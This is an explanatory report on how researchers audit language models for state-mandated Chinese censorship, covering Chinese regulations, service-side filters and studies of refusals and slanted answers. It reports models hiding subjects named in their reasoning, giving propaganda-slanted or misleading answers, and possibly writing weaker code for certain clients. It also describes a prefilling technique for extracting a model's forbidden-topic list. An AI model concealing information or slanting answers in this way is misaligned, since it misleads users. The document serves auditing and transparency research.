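# Auditing language models for state-mandated censorship from their internal representations

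## What state-mandated censorship of a language model is and where it sits

State-mandated censorship of a language model occurs when the model refuses to answer, leaves out information or slants its answer because a government's rules require it. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every modern chatbot runs on one. China's censorship rules for language models are the best documented, but other governments also make demands on models. An auditor can look for this censorship by questioning a model and judging its answers. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the auditor can also inspect the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

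In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the subject has been taboo in China ever since. A chatbot asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" might reply that it cannot discuss this. Another might reply that the government acted firmly to end a political disturbance and so secured the country's stability. A third might describe a trade fair that never took place, and a fourth might say plainly that soldiers fired on demonstrators.

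The refusal is the hardest of these answers to interpret. A filter may have stopped the question before any model received it, training may have taught the model to avoid the subject, or the model may decline most questions about killing. The model may give the official line because a developer trained it to prefer the government's account, or because its training text mostly contained that account. The imaginary trade fair may reflect ignorance, since small models invent facts on all sorts of subjects, but a model that has learned to avoid the truth could also invent an event in its place. Even the plain answer shows only that it wasn't censored on the route the auditor used to reach the model. On a Chinese website, a filter might delete the same answer before the user could finish reading it.

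### China's rules

Seven government departments issued the central regulation in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides it in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article names no specific events or people, so each company has to work out for itself whether, for example, a question about 1989 could fall under "harming the nation's image".

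Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 20 allows the regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Article 2 limits these requirements to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. On a plain reading, a developer that only published a model for download abroad would have no obligations under the Measures. But many developers also serve the public in China, and if they use the same model for both, the model they release abroad will keep whatever behavior they trained in for the Chinese market.

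A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements based on the clauses. It has been in force since 1 November 2025, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the standard lists 31 types of risk. The first eight come under the heading of violating core socialist values and follow Article 4 closely. Providers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update weekly. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of every listed risk.

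That pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's original output before any other processing. Providers therefore cannot rely on a keyword filter to pass the test, which gives them a reason to build censorship into the model itself, where an outside auditor can look for it.

The standard tests refusals separately, using two banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank contains questions the model must not answer, and it should refuse at least 95 percent of them. The other has to cover China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model should refuse no more than 5 percent of its questions. A model that must answer questions about China's political system without violating core socialist values is safest giving an approved answer, so the standard gives developers a reason to train slanted answers as well as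 refusals.

The standard's requirements may not all be equally binding. The 90 percent mark is in the body of the standard, but the question bank sizes and the two refusal thresholds are in an appendix headed "for reference". CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the standard as "not merely advisory" because providers must pass its tests to get approval for a public launch. The standard's introduction supports that reading, since it lists filing and registration as uses of the document. The keyword libraries and test questions are not public, so an auditor cannot check the topics a model avoids against an official list.

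The filing system has grown quickly. A company files its service with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but registers an application with a local office if it only calls a model that has already been filed. The regulator had approved 40 models and applications by early 2024, according to Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. By the end of 2025, 748 services had been filed and 435 applications registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which still cites the 2023 Measures as the basis for filing.

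The rules around the Measures changed during 2026. New measures for chatbots that simulate a human personality took effect on 15 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. That month the regulator also released a revised draft of its general rules for internet services for public comment. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft adds a section on AI and commits all such services to the Party's leadership and to core socialist values. Enforcement has also tightened. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites the regulator as saying that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had stepped up their review of training and output content. The enforcement campaign's declared targets were false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent material and harm to minors, so it is weak evidence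 of any new political demand.

### From the training text to the filter

Censorship can enter at any stage of a language model's training, or through the software that a service operator adds around the model.

Censorship can begin with the training text. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It cannot learn facts missing from that collection, and it tends to repeat what appears there often. Under the Chinese standard, providers are to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter what remains. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, judge that the scale of the data makes it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable. If they are right, many models will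 have learned facts that their developers do not want them to state.

Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Models learn to decline requests for bomb-making instructions at this stage, and a developer can use the same methods to teach a model to decline a question about 1989 or to answer with the official account. The "safety fine-tuning" in the Chinese standard is part of post-training. Post-training changes the model's parameters, but it does not necessarily erase what the model learned in pre-training.

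A system prompt, by contrast, can change a model's answers without changing its parameters. It is text, usually invisible to the user, that the operator places before the conversation, and it could include an instruction to stay positive about China. Another operator can run the same model with a different prompt. This variation was a problem for CEIAS when it questioned four Chinese models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Those hosts may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of a model, so the same question can get different answers depending on which host handles it.

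The service-side filter comes last. It is a separate program that checks what users type and what the model writes. Ablove and colleagues presented the first study of such filters in Chinese chatbots at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a script entered all 240 versions into the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen five times. The researchers decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

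They found blocking at three points:

- **At the input.** The service rejects the question before it searches the web or generates any text. DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and Kimi all did this to the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 when it came in Chinese, and also to a question about "May 35th", a coded name for 4 June.
- **After a web search.** DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes sent search results to the user's computer and then broke off before answering. Baidu-Chat could also stop before the results arrived.
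- **At the output.** The model writes some or all of an answer, and the service then withdraws it. Asked who leads China, Qwen sent the browser a correct answer that named Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content.

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao only 14. Input blocking hardly varied between runs, but output blocking varied widely. Of 349 cases in which a service withdrew its answer to a question, only 29 recurred in all five runs. An output filter reacts to the words the model produces, which differ each time.

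The traffic also showed refusals that no filter had caused. DeepSeek's model generated the same stock apology 36 times, for instance when asked what happened during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that ended in mass famine. These refusals were inconsistent. On average, a question that led to one did so in about three out of five runs. Qwen's answers about Qin Gang, the foreign minister whom China removed in 2023, also varied. One of its five answers called the removal a normal rotation of officials, while the other four cited reports of an extramarital affair. Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone was not reliable enough to satisfy the law, which would explain why the companies added filters. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. It also predates the standard that tests a model's raw output, and newer models may have more of the censorship built into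 the models themselves.

An internal audit misses the company's filters because they stay on its servers. A downloaded model consists of its parameters, also called weights, which hold the effects of the training text and of post-training. They do not hold the operator's system prompt, although an auditor can write one and observe its effects. An audit of the weights will therefore understate the censorship that a user in China encounters. Testing the website can lead to the opposite error of attributing a filter's work to the model. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes a test in which the group asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole text vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" did. The model was apparently about to name Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace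 Prize in 2010, so the censorship seems to have come from the service and not the model.

In early 2024, Yu put the same political questions to models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and to their versions on Chinese platforms. DeepSeek gave pro-government answers in both places, which suggests its slant lay in the weights. Qianwen (now better known as Qwen) and Baichuan sometimes changed their answers from one platform to the other. The design is sound, but the comparison is small and old, and Yu could not be sure that companies had used identical weights in both places.

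### Safety, ignorance and absorbed bias

Even inside the weights, a silence or a slant may have causes other than a government's rules.

Safety training makes models everywhere refuse some requests, and the wording of a refusal reveals little about whether safety training or state censorship caused it. When Ablove and colleagues asked in Chinese how to get around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, Kimi and Qwen both refused. A developer could class the question with requests for help breaking into computer systems, which many models decline without any state involvement. But the Firewall is itself a censorship tool, and a Chinese company has an obvious legal motive not to explain how to bypass it, which would produce the same short apology.

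A model's output may claim ignorance even when its weights contain the answer. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about China's place in its World Press Freedom Index, where the country ranked 178th of 180 in 2025, the reply was an apology that the model had not been trained to answer. That could be partly true. The group was testing V3, which first appeared in December 2024, so the weights may well have lacked the 2025 ranking. But Qwen's answer gave the 2024 ranking, and a model's description of its own training is poor evidence because training also shapes that description. An auditor would need to find out whether DeepSeek's weights contain an earlier ranking that its answers omit.

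Bias from the training text is even harder to separate from censorship. Yu asked Baichuan whether a rich person who pays more is entitled to better medical care. The model agreed in English and disagreed in Chinese. Article 4 prescribes no view on private medicine, and the most likely explanation is that English and Chinese writers argue the matter differently. But the Chinese internet is the product of decades of censorship, and a model trained on it inherits the effects without anyone having censored the model. The definition at the start of this section covers only what the rules require of the model, so a gap is state-mandated if the developer removed a source to comply with the standard, but not if the source had disappeared from the web years earlier. The two gaps may look identical in the model's outputs and in its internal representations, so proving that a state is the cause requires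 other evidence.

Comparing versions of a model can sometimes narrow the possible explanations for its answers. When asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law or rule by law, Baichuan's downloadable version wrote that politics can interfere with the courts, while its web version repeated the official position that the courts are independent. Both answered the question in the same language, so the language of the training text cannot by itself explain the difference.

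### Layers, activations and directions

The internal methods depend on how a transformer works, the design behind nearly all current language models. The program first cuts the question into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer does two things to the list for a given token. A part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "Square" can take on a different meaning after "Tiananmen" than after "Times". A small neural network then transforms the result. The layer adds both contributions to what was already there:

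h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention's contribution + network's contribution

After the last layer, the program uses the final token's list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to pick the next one. A refusal is a run in which tokens such as "I", "cannot" and "answer" are likely.

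The list h for one token at one layer is an activation. One can picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts and behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, so the further an activation extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept or behaviour is present. Multiplying the activation and the direction number by number and adding up the products measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

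In a three-dimensional example, the direction for "politically sensitive" might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. If a question about Tiananmen produces the activation (3, 4, 1), its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. If a question about the Eiffel Tower produces (1, −0.5, 2), its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0 × 2 = 0.2.

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on many sensitive questions and many harmless ones, average each group's activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. If all the sensitive ones concern China and all the harmless ones concern France, the direction may represent only the topic of China. Careful studies therefore match the two groups on everything except sensitivity, or test the direction on new questions.

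An auditor cannot read or change a model's activations through a chat window or a programming interface that returns only text. With the model's weights, an auditor can run it on their own hardware, record the activation at any layer, and change it mid-computation to see whether the answer changes. A company can do the same with a model it keeps private, but outsiders cannot, so the research concentrates on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers seldom publish the training text along with the weights, so an auditor usually cannot look up which sources a company excluded.

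## What testing the answers has found and what it misses

Most auditors examine only a model's answers. They send it a set of questions and count how often it refuses, gets the facts wrong or repeats an official position. This works on any model that returns text, including those whose weights outsiders cannot obtain. Such tests have found large differences between Chinese models and others, but the size of the difference depends on the questions, the language and who grades the answers.

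### Refusals and errors

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American. The questions cover events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. Each model went through 100 conversations, with the questions in a new random order each time. Human readers picked out the stock phrases the models used to decline, and a program then counted short answers containing those phrases as refusals.

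When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Some of these answers denied the premise of the question, as when one Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer on internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others contained made-up facts, such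 as one model's description of the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

The American models' errors are a useful baseline because no Chinese rule gave their developers a reason to hide these facts. If DeepSeek's model lacked the relevant knowledge about as often as the American models did, that would explain between a quarter and a half of its errors. A reader can't tell from a single wrong answer whether a lack of knowledge caused the error. Baichuan refused most often, but only about 8 percent of its answers contained completely inaccurate statements, which is within the range of the American models.

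Pan and Xu tried to rule out some explanations other than censorship. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models they could test in both languages did, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 questions on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, though sometimes only from the approved viewpoint. On these the Chinese models came much closer to the American ones, so a general reluctance to answer or weaker technology cannot explain the whole difference. Pan and Xu caution that they observed models at single points in time and did not show that regulation caused the refusals. They also used APIs rather than downloaded weights, so filters on the providers' servers may have produced some of the refusals.

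The test is also dated, since seven of the nine models are from 2023 and Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June of that year. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put the same questions, in Chinese, to a much newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, reports that a judge model classed 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (87 percent) as censored. A judge model can count slanted answers as censored, as well as refusals, so this result doesn't mean that Qwen refuses more than Baichuan did. Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether a person had checked its verdicts. The company also publishes a modified Qwen, which scored 4 out of 113, so it has an interest in showing a large contrast between the two models.

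### What DeepSeek's model writes before it answers

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, writes out its reasoning between two markers before it gives a final answer, so an auditor can compare the reasoning with the answer. But the reasoning is also output, generated token by token like the answer, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, wanted questions that only R1 would censor. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of them. Many asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. The researchers therefore built a new collection from 96 sensitive categories in an archive of deleted articles kept by China Digital Times, a media organisation that monitors Chinese censorship. They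 gathered matching questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only the remaining questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

R1 left its reasoning blank in all of these cases. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 percent of them and openly refused in the other 2.7 percent. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had always been an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory". The wording of the questions affected how often R1 refused. It openly refused 7.8 percent of the questions written by GPT-4o but only 1 percent of those from Twitter, so an auditor who relies on machine-written questions may overestimate how often R1 openly refuses users.

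Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that R1 had censored, so these percentages don't measure how often R1 censors prompts. They also used blank reasoning to recognise censorship, so they would have missed slanted answers that R1 gave after writing out its reasoning.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's interface, to comment on each as a social issue in China. Twelve topics got no answer. The interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and nothing for the other eight. These failures look more like the result of a service-side filter than of the model itself. For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's key words but the final answer contained none. This pattern was most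 common for questions about the legal system, politics and history, and it did not appear for any of 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage of 2021.

To find what R1 left out of its answers, Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek's V3 model write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it word by word with R1's own answer. R1's answers tended to lack terms related to transparency, government accountability and collective action by citizens, and some contained more official language than V3's.

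Both measurements are rough. An answer that discusses a scandal thoroughly but calls it "the incident" would share no key words with the question. V3 is also a poor standard of openness, and when Reporters Without Borders asked it about press freedom, it responded with an apology. Comparing R1 with V3 may therefore miss whatever both models leave out. Still, the result shows that R1 can name a subject in one text and then omit it from the final answer, so a user who sees only that answer has no sign that the model had identified the subject.

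Blank reasoning often precedes a refusal but does not reliably predict one. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined 300 answers from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Blank reasoning preceded 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the answers with blank reasoning were refusals. Some of the others were short replies to harmless questions. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning made a refusal somewhat more likely but rarely caused one by itself.

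### Finding forbidden topics without a list

Pan and Xu, Naseh and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all began with subjects already known to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues built a program that begins with only the phrase "a sensitive topic". It uses prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that would otherwise refuse to list its forbidden topics may continue the list if its reply already begins "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)".

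The program, which they call a crawler, then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a term at random from those found so far, prefills a reply about it, and keeps the first ten terms in the list that the model writes.
2. It translates any Chinese terms into English and discards those too close in meaning to a term it already has.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new term and then respond to them, this time without any prefilling. If the model refuses at least half the time, the term counts as forbidden and can start a new round.

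The last step is essential because a model forced to produce a list will produce one whether or not the items are true. Checking with a simple question like "What do you think of this topic?" was not enough, because it missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as questions about the model's personal preferences.

Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tulu 3, the only model they tried whose forbidden topics were known. Its developers have published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics the model should refuse. The abstract reports that the crawler found 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, although the counts in the results add up to 30. This was barely better than asking Tulu directly to list its forbidden topics, which found 28 with fewer prompts.

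The crawler did much better on the 70-billion-parameter R1. Direct questions failed to bring up the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, among others. Llama 3.3, the American model DeepSeek used to make this version of R1, refused none of these topics. Because DeepSeek has not published its training data, nobody can tell how many topics the crawler missed.

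Rager and colleagues also tested R1-1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity had trained further to remove the censorship. Perplexity had found no political censorship in the model using a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues searched a compressed copy for topics it would refuse. The copy stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but rounds the numbers. It refused ten groups of topics, none of which the uncompressed model refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model left its reasoning blank and apologised, while the uncompressed model described pro-democracy protests led by students and workers.

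Rounding a model's numbers cannot add anything to what it learned about Chinese politics, so the most likely explanation is that Perplexity's training had weakened the refusals without erasing them, and that the rounding was enough to bring them back. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed model to its customers, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An audit of one copy of a model may therefore be wrong about another copy with the same name.

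The crawler needs an interface that allows prefilling, and Rager and colleagues note that OpenAI, Gemini and Grok do not offer one. It also finds only refusals, so it would miss any topic on which a model readily gives the official line.

### Slanted answers

Researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to set out its rules for answering a question about China's international reputation, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). Qwen3 wrote that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep the answer positive. A model's account of its own training is weak evidence, but this one was a reason to examine Qwen's answers.

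Frank (2026) examined such answers in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a larger study that also probed and altered the models' activations. In the Chinese-language test, four small open-weight models answered 16 accusatory or provocative questions on eight topics, and human readers coded the answers. An answer can fit more than one category, so a row can add up to more than 100 percent.

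| Model | Developer | Refused | Official line | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 0% | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0% | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% |

GLM-4 was by far the most accurate of the four models, well ahead of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but an auditor who counted only refusals would call it the most censored and find nothing wrong with Qwen or DeepSeek. Two readers coded every answer. They agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals and well on which repeated the official line, but only modestly on which were evasive, so the 59 percent for Phi-4-mini is the least certain of the high figures.

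Each model gave 32 answers, but Frank's counts imply that half of them come from repeat runs of the same questions with an unrelated direction ablated, so each row rests on only 16 different questions. Ablating that direction did not affect how often the models gave the official line.

The language of the question greatly affected the answers. Zhipu's reasoning model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, and many of its other answers leaned towards the official line. The model evidently had the facts but withheld them in Chinese. The comparison is less reliable for some other models, because the English set included neutrally worded questions and the Chinese set did not. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5 percent of questions in English and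 25 percent in Chinese, and the harsher wording could account for part of that increase. Microsoft's Phi-4 also refused some questions in Chinese but none in English, so a difference between languages does not by itself indicate Chinese censorship.

SpeechMap, a public research project, found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 models in May 2025. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English, and patchy in Finnish, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

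### Eight questions, then thirty-two

Frank also ran a much wider test of 46 models from 28 developers, using questions about China and matched questions about other countries. For example, a question about Tiananmen was matched with one about Kent State, the American university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Each model's score was how much more often it censored the questions about China than their counterparts.

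The test suggested that censorship of Chinese subjects was widespread when it used eight questions of each kind, but most of the effect disappeared with 32 of each. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points to 9, for a DeepSeek V3 model from 75 to −3, and for MiniMax from 61 to 0. The gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 to 74. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 had final gaps within ten points of zero. Only four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38, and a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan at 21.

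The small sample that Frank blames can hardly be the whole explanation. One changed answer in eight does move a score by 12.5 points, but if Kimi's true gap were nine points, eight questions chosen at random would almost never show a gap of 88. Something else probably changed between the runs, perhaps the questions or the hosts running the models. Frank reached the models through OpenRouter, the service whose differing hosts had caused problems for CEIAS. The large gap in Amazon's model is another reason for caution, since an American model has no evident reason to follow Chinese rules.

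### From refusal to slant in the Qwen family

Frank's best-known claim is that newer Qwen models have replaced refusals with slanted answers. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused 1 of the 16 Chinese questions. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4, and the two Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 refused none. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official line). The average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00 across the three generations.

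The fall from 4 refusals in 16 to none in 16 is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test shows how weak. Suppose that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, and that the four refusals simply fell at random among their 32 answers. The chance that all four would belong to Qwen3-8B is

16/32 × 15/31 × 14/30 × 13/29 ≈ 0.05.

The chance that all four would belong to Qwen3.5-9B is the same, so a difference this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10) even if nothing had changed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below one in twenty.

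Adding the answers from Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller of the new models, lowers p to about 0.01, but this wrongly treats two closely related models answering the same questions as independent. Gemini also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short stock statements, as resembling refusals. Counting them as refusals makes the comparison 4 against 2 and raises p to about 0.65. Refusals also rose before they fell. Frank calls the pattern suggestive and not a general law. The slant scores are more striking, because all four models scored above 4 on questions about China and close to 1 on the matching questions about Western countries.

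A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), found a similar shift in models that accept pictures. The researchers collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. Most of the answers described photographs of politically sensitive subjects, in Chinese or English. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with a list of facts it should contain and judged whether the answer promoted the Chinese government's account. GPT-5.5 then judged all the answers again as a check.

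Across four generations of Qwen, the share of slanted answers rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent. The share of refusals went from 9.0 percent to 5.4, 2.0 and 4.6 percent. Each figure is based on 2,412 answers, so a few odd replies could not have produced the rise in slant. Slanted answers usually replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. One model described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

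Four generations are too few to establish a trend at the usual 0.05 significance level. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, two of which run steadily up or down, so even a perfect rise has p = 2/24, or 0.083. A rise could also have other causes, since the newest model has more parameters and a different design from the oldest. The typical answer grew from about 200 to about 800 characters, which leaves more room for a sentence that a judge might flag. A more capable model may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model can hardly slant its account of an event it hasn't recognised.

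Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, refusals also rose in Frank's test but fell in the test by Yang's team. The results may both be right, since the models and questions differed, but together they are better evidence that slant grew than that refusals steadily declined.

Yang and colleagues found that language had a stronger effect than Pan and Xu had reported. The models slanted 16 percent of their answers in Chinese and 6 percent in English, and all nine, including the two from outside China, slanted more in Chinese. The seven models from China slanted 12.9 percent of their answers, compared with 4.0 percent for the other two. This difference came mostly from the sensitive pictures and nearly vanished on permitted subjects such as the official portrait of Mao. With only two models from outside China, though, it was not statistically significant.

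### Chinese models that criticise the government

One of two autumn 2026 tests of newer models is a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics, which the German AI company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

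Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found that some Chinese models readily criticise the Chinese government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a recent Zhipu model, answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Vals asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages. It varied what the models knew about the user and tested them with and without the software that lets a model act as an agent.

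Ozerov's team measured what they call pro-China lean. An answer leans if it agrees with official positions, presents the government favourably by Western liberal standards, or favours state authority on a question of values. This is broader than censorship, because a model that truthfully credits the government with reducing poverty could count as leaning even though it has hidden nothing.

The candid answer about human rights is consistent with Frank's finding that GLM-4 was mostly accurate in Chinese. The Aleph Alpha figures cover three other developers, and Zhipu's models may be less restricted than theirs. But GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, was open in English and much less so in Chinese, and one English answer from GLM-5.3 Flash is not enough to tell how it would respond to a user in China. Companies under the same rules evidently train their models differently, and models from the same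 company also differ.

### Blind spots

Auditors often measure refusals because a simple program can count them. Yang and colleagues tested how much such programs miss. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73 percent of the open refusals in their collection but only 4.6 percent of the slanted answers, which can mislead without an apology, for example by calling a detention camp a training centre. Three automatic detectors based on wording and length, used together, still missed 83.5 percent of the slanted answers.

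Someone therefore has to read the answers, and when there are thousands, researchers usually have another language model judge them. Frank compared judge models with a human reader on 96 answers about sensitive Chinese subjects. The human classed 16 percent as evasive, Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 32 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 percent. Of the answers that only Gemini classed as evasive, the human judged most to be incomplete but partly factual, or even accurate. A second human reader agreed closely with the first on evasion, so one lenient reader does not explain the gap. Gemini also produced the slant scores for the Qwen family, so those scores may be too high. Some other models could not be used as judges because they refused to classify political answers.

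Yang and colleagues found that their judge models made the opposite error. Three human experts labelled 200 of the study's answers, and each of the two judges caught fewer than half of those that most of the experts considered slanted. When the judges did call an answer slanted, the experts usually agreed. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because two-thirds of Frank's answers came from models with altered activations, while Yang's judges read ordinary answers and had to quote the words they objected to. But an auditor cannot correct a judge's count by a fixed factor, because even the direction of the error depends on the task. The choice of judge also changes the findings. By Claude's labels, the Chinese models gave slanted answers at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but the ratio was 1.6 by both GPT-5.5's labels and those of the human majority. The experts often disagreed with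 one another about what counted as slanted.

A test also misses subjects that its designers did not think of. Pan and Xu found one by accident when they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall and it refused. They guess that a nearby inscription praising Mao was responsible. Rager's crawler can find some such subjects, but only where the model refuses.

Political content in a prompt may also affect how a model performs tasks that are not political. Hirundo, a company that sells modified models, had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Known attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group exposed users' private data, compared with about a third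 of those for a neutral client. Hirundo tested only one model and, of eleven tasks, reported the one with the clearest gap. It says it cannot tell whether the difference was deliberate. The Interim Measures do not require models to write less secure code for particular clients, so this is not evidence of state-mandated censorship. However, a test that only asked questions about Chinese history would have missed the difference.

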